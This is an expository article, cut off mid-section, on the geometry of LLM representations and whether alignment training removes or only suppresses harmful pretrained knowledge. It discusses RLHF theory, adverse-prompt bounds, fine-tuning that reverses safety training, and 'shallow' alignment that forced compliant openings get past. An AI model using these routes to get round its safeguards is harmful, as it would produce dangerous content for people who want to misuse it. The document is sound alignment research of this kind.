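# Pretrained and Aligned Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models

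## Representations, manifolds and the two stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Developers train one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and becomes a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses harmful requests. This produces an aligned model, which developers usually release as a "chat" or "instruct" model.

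Suppose someone types, "Write an email that tricks a pensioner into giving away her bank password." A base model treats this as text to continue. It may write the email, add more requests of the same kind as if completing a list, or produce a forum reply telling the poster off, since the web contains all of these. The aligned version will usually decline and perhaps offer advice on spotting such emails. Post-training may have dismantled the structure inside the base model that could have written the email, or it may have left that structure nearly whole and made its use unlikely. Some researchers argue for the second possibility in geometric terms. They hold that aligned models stay connected to harmful knowledge from pretraining, and they call the surviving structure a "manifold".

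A model is called "aligned" because of what its training was meant to do, even if the training didn't fully succeed. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official instruct release, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The two figures for harmful requests come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, but neither model refuses everything it should.

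### From tokens to representations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of *d* numbers that researchers call its embedding; *d* is 768 in the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer does roughly this:

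new vector = old vector + attention update + feedforward update

The attention update brings in information from other positions, while the feedforward update depends only on the vector at the token's own position. Each layer computes its updates from the vector and adds them to it instead of replacing it, so researchers call this running total the residual stream. A representation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

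After the last layer, the model uses the final vector *h* to compute a score for every token *t* in the vocabulary, ⟨*w*ₜ, *h*⟩ + *b*ₜ, where *w*ₜ is the token's output vector and *b*ₜ is a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Whatever affects the next token has to pass through *h*, so people look there for traces of alignment. Training changes the representations indirectly, by changing the weights that govern every layer's updates. The weights are the same for all inputs, but changing them shifts the representations of different inputs by different amounts.

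### What each stage of training does

Pretraining rewards a model only for assigning a high probability to the token that came next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the whole process for one family of models, including the data, in *Olmo 3*. They trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main run, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents.

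The pretraining objective does not distinguish good text from bad, and the web contains both. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a classification prompt to label three million web pages from common sources of training data. It labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic, compared with 3.9% for FineWeb and 2.11% for C4, both of which had already been filtered by keyword. If toxic pages are of average length, even the lowest rate means about 21 billion toxic tokens in every trillion.

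Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example conversations, including polite refusals, and train the model to imitate the assistant's turns. The loss is computed as in pretraining, but only on the assistant's tokens.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead of example answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a second network. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one,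 with a frozen copy of the model as the reference.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning. RLVR replaces human judgement with a checker, and the model gets a reward when, for example, its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists settings for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in which the reward is ten times the checker's score and the Kullback–Leibler penalty has a weight of 0.01. A reward for correct mathematics does not measure harm, so some post-training is not safety training, and a difference between a base model and its aligned version may be unrelated to refusal.

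Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns corrections to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. Anyone who has a copy of the model can therefore train it further with modest computing resources.

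Post-training has grown relative to pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of base training and nine of post-training for their 32-billion-parameter Think model. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 processors, generating over 100 million attempts at tasks. Published work on representations relies heavily on smaller and older models such as GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a model post-trained on that scale.

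### What "manifold" means

In mathematics, a manifold of dimension *k* is a space in which every point has a surrounding patch that matches a patch of flat *k*-dimensional space, with the same *k* everywhere. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because a short enough piece of it can be straightened into a line. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold. A figure eight is not a manifold because four arms meet at its crossing, and even a tiny patch around that point doesn't match a piece of a line. A sheet with a thread glued to it is not a manifold either, because its dimension drops from two to one where the thread joins the sheet. Mathematicians call shapes made of pieces with different dimensions stratified spaces, and *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) finds signs of this structure in a network that learned to play a game.

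Papers on language models use "manifold" in this strict sense and in two much looser ones. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) uses the strict sense, hypothesizing that at each layer, all the vectors that any text could produce lie on one smooth, connected surface whose dimension is far below *d*. In six models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Mabrok estimated that the surface's dimension was 1 to 3% of *d* and that its curvature was consistent with a smooth surface. The hypothesis is meaningful only with a limit on how sharply the surface can bend, because any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve if the curve can bend without limit.

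Other authors use "manifold" to mean the region that a model's activations occupy. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that reasoning trajectories occupy "manifolds" of intrinsic dimension about 20 to 25. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small neighbourhood. This measures how spread out a cloud of points is, and it can be calculated whether or not the cloud is a manifold.

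Researchers also use "manifold" figuratively, to mean roughly whatever the model has learned. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast time series, and concluded that pretraining builds the manifold while fine-tuning picks out directions on it. They took a single weighted sum of the frozen model's activations as it read 1,920 pieces of ordinary text. The nearest matches to the resulting curves covered 686 different real time series, compared with 54 when the weights were random. A randomly initialised network needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the pretrained one to reach the same forecasting error. These results show that pretraining leaves something reusable behind, but they don't test whether it is a manifold. The claim about alignment has the same structure, with harmful text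 in place of time series, and needs the same care.

### The days of the week

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of how much these readings can differ. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the representations of weekday names lie in calendar order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, an arrangement that cannot fit on a single axis. Phrases for early or late in the day moved a weekday's representation towards that of the neighbouring day, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

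In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used the ring to steer Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the model's activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and overwrote the model's activations with points along the curve. As they moved from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. When they moved along a straight line instead, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days. In this case, the curve seems to reflect structure that the model uses.

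A curve through the seven weekday representations also includes the points between them, which nobody observed. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses the arcs between days. They changed activations at layer 2, where the rest of the network still has to process the changes, instead of at layer 28, near the output. The smooth transition became a series of steps, with behaviour changing little near each day and then switching quickly. Clock times shifted the weekday representations by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

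Ordinary text did not fill the gaps either. Representations from nearly 33,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday were widely scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, seven clusters remained. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so they may be the example most likely to form separate clusters. It also isn't settled that low sensitivity marks the regions where natural activations occur.

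Models may not compute with the circle, though Engels and colleagues found evidence that they use it for calendar arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 with the same mechanism it uses for plain numbers, gets 14, and converts that to February in later layers. The circle was present at the word "August" but missing where the addition happened. So a clear shape in the representations doesn't establish that the model computes with it.

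### Do language models' representations form manifolds?

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that a concept's representations should preserve its geometry. It treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as years on a line or hues on a wheel. If each value has its own direction in representation space, and the mapping between values and directions is continuous both ways, the directions must form a shape with the same topology as the concept. The paper also assumes that for nearby values *z* and *z*′, the cosine similarity of their representations depends only on the distance between the values. For small distances, the similarity is then about 1 − *c* × distance² for some positive *c*. Two unit vectors with that similarity are about √(2*c*) × distance apart, so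 lengths measured along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept, however much the curve twists through the surrounding space.

The data fit the theory reasonably well. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. The other two main examples, colours and dates, come from an OpenAI model that embeds text rather than generating it. The theory also implies that a concept with seven separate values should give seven separate points, which is consistent with the weekday result.

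The best evidence that a model uses a curved representation comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The researchers averaged the model's layer-2 activations for each position in a line, from 1 to 150 characters. The averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Deleting those dimensions hurt the model's predictions badly only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the average for one character count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions, rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the count is near the limit. These results are causal evidence that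 a production model uses a one-dimensional manifold in a computation, though only for one quantity.

On the other side, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, built a statistical test for whether token embeddings lie on a manifold. On a *k*-dimensional manifold, the number of tokens within a distance *r* of a given token grows like *r* to the power *k*, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of *r* gives a straight line of slope *k*. A significant break in the slope counts against a manifold at that point. They found such breaks at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 of about 50,000 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 of about 32,000 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B. That is only around one token in a thousand, but a manifold must be regular at every point, and passing the test at the other tokens isn't evidence of regularity there. The estimated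 dimension also varied widely between tokens. In Mistral 7B, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 9 to 220.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold with sharper bends than the test allowed for could produce the same breaks. The test also covers only the embeddings that enter the first layer. Mabrok claims smoothness for later layers, so the two findings can both be true. However, Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities among the tokens persist in the output of a typical transformer, the kind of network that language models use.

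None of these studies covered harmful content. Years and character counts have a natural order, so researchers can check whether a curve follows it. Harmful text ranges from insults to fraud to weapons chemistry, and it is hard to say what the coordinates on a surface of such text would be. Until someone fits that surface and tests it between the data points, a "harmful manifold" can only mean a region of representation space.

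### Directions, subspaces and probes

Most experiments on alignment study directions or subspaces, which are simpler than manifolds. A direction is a single axis in representation space, and a subspace is the flat space spanned by several directions, like the six-dimensional one in the line-breaking study. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a representation's numbers and compares it with a threshold.

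Two dimensions are enough to see how they behave. Imagine a model with *d* = 2 and four requests, with these invented representations:

| Request | Representation | Probe score | After deleting the direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, chemistry | (1, 1) | 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Harmless, computing | (1, 3) | 5 | (−1, 2) |
| Harmful, chemistry | (3, 2) | 8 | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Harmful, computing | (3, 4) | 10 | (−1, 2) |

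The harmless requests average (1, 2) and the harmful ones (3, 3), so the direction from harmless to harmful is (2, 1). The "refusal direction" in the alignment literature is a difference of this kind. Used as a probe, the direction scores each request at twice the first number plus the second, and a threshold of 6.5 separates harmful from harmless without error. The direction can also be used to change a request's representation. Adding (2, 1) to the harmless chemistry request gives (3, 2), which is the harmful chemistry request. Subtracting each point's component along the direction makes the harmful and harmless versions of each subject identical. Chemistry and computing remain distinct, so removing what marks a request as harmful need not remove what the model has learned about the subject.

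In the same example, a probe that uses only the first number, with a threshold of 2, also classifies all four requests perfectly. But adding (2, 0) to the harmless chemistry request gives (3, 1), which matches none of the four. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't identify the direction the model uses. It also doesn't show that the property lies along a line. Gurnee and colleagues could predict character count from a weighted sum with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the representation was a curve.

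In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. They argue that either claim makes sense only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. In their example, a network learned to play the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

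Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding directions without labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can capture a curved surface either with a compact group of directions that spans it or with many directions that each respond to a small part of it. A long list of seemingly separate features may therefore describe a single surface.

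### Reachable, suppressed, removed

Experimenters can test whether someone can get harmful content out of an aligned model, and by what means, but they can't test whether the content is still "in" the model because that question is too vague.

Content is reachable through an input if some prompt makes the unaltered model produce it. It is reachable through activations if an experimenter can produce it by changing the model's representations while it runs, as with the vector (2, 1) above. It is reachable through weights if a small change to the weights, such as a short LoRA run, makes the model produce it. The first method requires only a chat window, while the other two require the model's files, which anyone can download for an open-weight model such as Beam.

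A state that an experimenter can create by editing activations may not be one that a prompt can produce. An experimenter can put Llama 3.1 8B into a state halfway between Monday and Tuesday, but Gupta and colleagues found no sign that natural text systematically puts it there. Similarly, if adding a vector makes an aligned model write the scam email, it doesn't follow that some prompt would produce the same state. If a prompt does work, an experimenter could always copy the activations it produced, but that doesn't show whether adding a single direction would be enough. Failed searches for a prompt are the least informative, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token prompts, and no test covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

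Changes to the weights raise a different problem. With enough training, almost any network will learn to write scam emails, even if its pretraining data contained none, and the training examples may themselves supply the content. The smaller the change, the stronger the evidence that the network already had the ability, so the test requires a way to measure the size of the change.

The same measure distinguishes suppressed content from removed content. Content is suppressed if the model rarely produces it but someone can recover it with little effort, and removed if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it for the first time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comparable model with no exposure to scam emails needs 5,000 examples to learn to write good ones. If the aligned model needs only 50, post-training had suppressed the ability. If it needs 4,800, post-training had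 effectively removed the ability, and if it needs 2,000, part of the ability had survived. Roger and colleagues made this type of measurement when they compared a pretrained starting point with a random one, though in a field where nobody was trying to remove anything.

Neither low probability nor a successful probe is enough to show which of the two descriptions is correct. A base model might write the email once in a hundred tries and its aligned version once in ten million, and both descriptions would still fit. If a probe can pick out requests for a dangerous synthesis from an aligned model's activations, then the model represents what the user is asking for, but it may still be unable to supply a single correct step.

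## What the training objective implies about suppression and removal

Part of the case that post-training only suppresses harmful content is mathematical and doesn't require looking inside a model. RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the distribution of answers that achieves this maximum has an exact formula.

### The optimum of reward training

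Take a single prompt. Let *p*(*y*) be the base model's probability for an answer *y*, π(*y*) the probability after training, *r*(*y*) the reward, and β the weight of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β KL(π‖*p*), where KL(π‖*p*) = Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/*p*(*y*)]

Now define another distribution, *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, where the constant *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective leaves

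β log *Z* − β KL(π‖*q*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is *q*. At the optimum, an answer's aligned probability is therefore its base probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO builds on the same formula. The formula doesn't cover SFT, which has neither a reward nor a penalty.

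Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1, harmless answers earn 10 points more than harmful ones, and β is 1. The odds of a harmful answer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by exp(−10), or about 0.000045. The probability falls to about 5 in a million. The result depends heavily on the ratio of the reward gap to β:

| Reward gap divided by β | Probability of a harmful answer, starting from 0.1 |
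| --- | --- |
| 5 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 in a million |
| 20 | 2 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

The last row is plausible because it corresponds to the settings quoted earlier for a small OLMo 2 model, although that model was rewarded for correct answers.

### What "not zero" establishes

None of these probabilities is zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls this kind of alignment "support-preserving" because every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. The paper concludes that reweighting can never match a procedure that deletes the harmful answers.

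A nonzero probability of harmful output doesn't show that a model learned anything harmful, because a softmax gives every token, and therefore every string, some probability. A model trained only on cookbooks would assign a positive probability to correct instructions for making nerve gas, and so would a network that picked every token at random. If a nonzero probability were enough to make content usefully reachable, no model could count as clean. The argument therefore has to be about how large the probability is. Five in a million is a real risk for a service that receives 100 million requests for harmful content, since it would produce about 500 harmful answers, whereas 10⁻⁴³⁵ is negligible unless something can raise it.

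Dutt and colleagues also wrapped a range of models in safety filters and gave the filters increasing numbers of queries. The measured rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harmful outputs with a keyword rule, which can flag harmless text, so part of the remaining rate may be false positives.

At the optimum, if two harmful answers earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the base model writes a competent scam email 8% of the time and a garbled one 2% of the time, then in the example with a gap of 10, both become about 20,000 times rarer, but the competent email is still four times as likely. The cookery model does not favor the competent email in this way. So the optimum does imply suppression in an important sense, because the aligned model's rare harmful answers are the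 ones the base model would have given.

This depends on the reward treating all harmful answers alike. If the competent email scored five points below the garbled one, it would end up about 37 times less likely. It also depends on training reaching the optimum, which assumes training can set the probability of each answer separately. In a real network, all answers share the same weights, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives early stopping and limited capacity as reasons a trained model may not match this type of solution.

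*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) points out that a preference loss depends only on the difference in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both more likely, as long as the preferred one gains more. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best result any algorithm could achieve for a fixed reward and base model, on the grounds that nobody can otherwise tell how close current methods come.

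Even if a model reached the optimum exactly, that would not show whether training had removed content or only suppressed it, because the formula describes the model's outputs, not how hard it would be to bring the content back.

### Behaviour expectation bounds

A tiny probability matters more if some input can make it large. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, such an input always exists. Their framework, behaviour expectation bounds, gives every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and rates a model by the expected score of its next sentence. The main assumption is that the model's distribution over text is a mixture:

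*P* = α *P*₋ + (1 − α) *P*₊

Here *P*₋ is a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt, *P*₊ is a better-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. When the model reads a prompt *s*, the weights shift according to Bayes' rule:

odds of *P*₋ after *s* = [α / (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)]

Text that is more typical of *P*₋ than of *P*₊ raises the weight of *P*₋. The second assumption is that the components remain distinguishable, so each sentence typical of *P*₋ adds at least *D* on average to the log-odds of *P*₋ over *P*₊. Therefore, some prompt of about [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / *D* sentences brings the model's expected score to within ε of the bad component's level.

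The numerator grows only with the logarithm of the bad component's rarity, so training that makes the component a million times rarer adds just log(1,000,000), or 13.8. Wolf and colleagues estimated *D* at about 20 for one behaviour in Llama 2 13B chat, so this would increase the required prompt length by less than one sentence. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best behaved adds only 6.9 to the numerator. An opening instruction to behave well helps more, because the required prompt length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for *P*₊ and have a similar effect.

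There is no known way to extract the components from a real model, so the experiments used stand-ins. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to display the bad side of a behaviour, then compared it with the original on increasingly long adverse contexts. The original's predictions converged on those of the stand-in, and its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the theoretical prediction. The estimate of *D* was five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

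Any distribution can be split in two somehow, but the mixture assumption requires *P*(*s*) to be at least α*P*₋(*s*) for every text *s*, however long. This limits how much the aligned model can reduce the probability of bad text relative to *P*₋. Suppose alignment instead halved that relative probability with each further bad sentence. The reduction would be a factor of about a million after 20 sentences and a trillion after 40, so no fixed α would fit. This choice of *P*₋ would then fail the theorem's assumption, even though the model would still give every bad text a positive probability. Showing that bad behaviour is reachable through an input therefore requires a particular claim about how the model responds to accumulating evidence, in addition to nonzero probability.

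Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that training text comes from many sources, some of them badly behaved. This is reasonable for a base model, but post-training need not preserve the mixture, because developers can train a model to refuse after adverse contexts too. The convergence experiment is some evidence that Llama 2 behaved as if it had a badly behaved component, but only for the two attitudes tested, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration". A model that can adopt a hostile attitude doesn't necessarily contain the information needed to make a weapon, and the theorem only concerns whether the next sentence scores badly.

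### Elasticity

The bounds assume frozen weights. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to return an aligned model to its pretrained behaviour, and calls this tendency elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. A text with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a text with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. They suppose that a model of limited size compresses all its training data together and learns probabilities that are averages over the datasets, weighted by size. A small dataset has little weight, so new data disturbs the model's fit to it the most. If the pretraining set is *k* times as large as the alignment set, and someone adds a third set much smaller than either, the fit to the alignment data worsens about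 *k* times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. With a million pretraining documents and a thousand alignment examples, it worsens about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both and the weaker spring stretches further.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, which describes real training only loosely. Its size-weighted average ignores the order of the data, but developers fine-tune a model after pretraining, usually without any pretraining text. Taken literally, the average would also give the thousand alignment examples a weight of 0.1%, which is hard to reconcile with how much a modest amount of SFT changes a base model's answers. The proof also assumes that each dataset has a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution in which a few items account for much of the total. Ji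 and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards its starting point than away from it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were sizeable, such as 0.227 against 0.323 for Llama 3 8B on the instruction dataset Alpaca, while others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA. The lower loss isn't secure evidence that moving back is easier, because earlier checkpoints may simply write more predictable answers, and predictable text gives a lower loss whichever way the model is moving.

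In the other experiments, Ji and colleagues tested for what they call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The good examples were safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset in one task and positive film reviews in the other. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but declined faster when trained on a small number of bad examples and ended up worse. The decline then slowed. The initial drop was also steeper for larger Qwen models, across sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and for TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

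A fast drop could mean that the model is returning to what it learned in pretraining, or that it is learning bad behaviour from the bad examples, which larger models could do faster. Ji and colleagues had no comparison model pretrained without unsafe text, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the test on newer models and added controls. They gave base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B safety training, then trained them on unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models first fine-tuned to misbehave likewise returned to normal after a few steps on benign data. Further training therefore seems to pull a model back towards its state before the previous round of training, rather than towards harm in particular.

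Huang and colleagues explain this by how SFT changes probabilities. Each step moves the model's predictions towards the training data and away from the tokens it currently rates most likely. The second effect is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and in the simplest version of their theory, its strength depends on the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is 1 if every refusal opens with the same token and 0.1 if refusals open with ten equally likely tokens. As predicted, models that had learned refusals from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied ones. This held even when the later data was Alpaca, which has nothing to do with safety, so unsafe examples can't have caused that loss. However, all the models had also trained on Alpaca just before their safety training, so it wasn't an entirely neutral choice.

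Elasticity doesn't explain everything Huang and colleagues found. After reversing the safety training, they picked checkpoints whose safety scores matched the original baseline and trained them on the safe answers again. Checkpoints that had received more safety training in the first round relearned it faster. The same was true of misbehaviour. A model can therefore return to its old behaviour and still be affected by the training in between.

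### Changes by token position

The derivation above treats the answer as a single unit, but a model writes it one token at a time. Suppose the opening of an answer already determines its reward, so that every continuation earns the same. The factor exp(*r*/β) is then the same for all continuations and cancels out. The optimal model therefore continues exactly as the base model would, and alignment changes only the choice of opening.

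Real models come close to this pattern. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that their predictions differed mostly at the first few tokens of the answer, which researchers call shallow alignment. If the model is made to start its answer without refusing, its later predictions are largely those of the base model.

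*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examines what remains of the base model at later positions in an answer. For harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. The paper also counts "base-favoured" tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. After harmful requests, there were about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 after benign requests. Most were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting, not harmful words.

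The counts are weaker evidence of incomplete training than they seem. Two different distributions over the same vocabulary must each favour some tokens, because both sum to one, so even a perfectly safe model would have base-favoured tokens. The counts also compare a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 instruct model, so some of the differences may come from the change of release. Bach and colleagues provide better evidence that the tokens matter. When they penalised base-favoured tokens during generation, the share of answers that turned out harmful after a forced compliant opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most general benchmarks. But the penalty also raised the KL divergence to between 6 and 10, many times what the original alignment had produced, so it did much more than complete the original training.

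Young explains why changes concentrate at the start of a response in reward training with a KL penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with a refusal or with compliance, and that refusals are always harmless and compliance is always harmful. The expected harm is 0.5 before the first token. After that token, it is either 0 or 1 and never changes again. Young proves that the training signal from harm at each position is a covariance between the expected harm after a token and the weight changes that would make that token more likely. This covariance is zero where the choice of token can't affect the expected harm, and small where the choice has only a small effect.

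In practice, an answer can start badly and recover, or start with a warning and then comply, so later tokens usually carry some signal. Young also shows that, because all positions share the same weights, training for the opening can shift later predictions as a side effect. Such shifts are uncorrelated with harm. The divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured at later positions could be one of these side effects. Measuring how often the model returns to a refusal from each position would test this.

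Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation, which covers SFT and DPO. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can already finish it. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the token's current probability, so training on a token that the base model predicts with probability 0.99 barely changes the model. Their theorem assumes that later tokens are nearly certain. In their measurements on 256 harmful instructions, the probabilities given by Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose sharply after the first few tokens, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the gradient is still half its maximum, so the mechanism probably weakens learning at later positions without stopping it.

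The preference data may also contribute. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on preference data truncated at various points, and found that what distinguishes preferred answers is often concentrated in their early tokens.

Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, but other results suggest that this is too strong for post-training in general. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training in DPO and measured how far three models suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the new order. DPO trains on complete rejected answers, including their later tokens, so it can provide a signal where Young's version of reward training provides none.

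A model can also differ from its base throughout an answer for reasons unrelated to safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a system that assesses a request and commits to a decision before replying. Its predictions stayed far from the base model's at every position, but so did the predictions of an unaligned version that used the same format. Distance from the base model is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own.

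A model can carry information about harm deep into an answer even when its next-token predictions make little use of it and stay close to the base model's. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. A linear probe at the marker could distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and the paper reports that the separation became clearer the further the answer had gone. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer.

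## The argument that alignment protects only part of the pretrained space

In 2025, Jiawei Lian, Jianhong Pan and colleagues proposed a geometric theory of how suppressed knowledge survives alignment. They argue that alignment creates only local "safety regions" in a model's "knowledge manifold", while pretrained knowledge stays globally connected to harmful concepts. On this view, safeguards must fail for inputs outside the safety regions, however thoroughly developers train the model on inputs within them.

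According to the theory, alignment has no effect on inputs unlike its training data, and harmless and harmful knowledge form a single connected space. The lemmas and theorems concern only the first claim, which is about generalisation, and not the second, which is about shape. A safety region in this theory is a set of inputs, whereas *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) looks for safety regions among a model's weights.

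### The combined loss and Lemma 1

Lian and colleagues start from a loss that they intend to cover all the common alignment methods:

*L*(θ) = *L*ₐ(θ) + γ *R*(θ)

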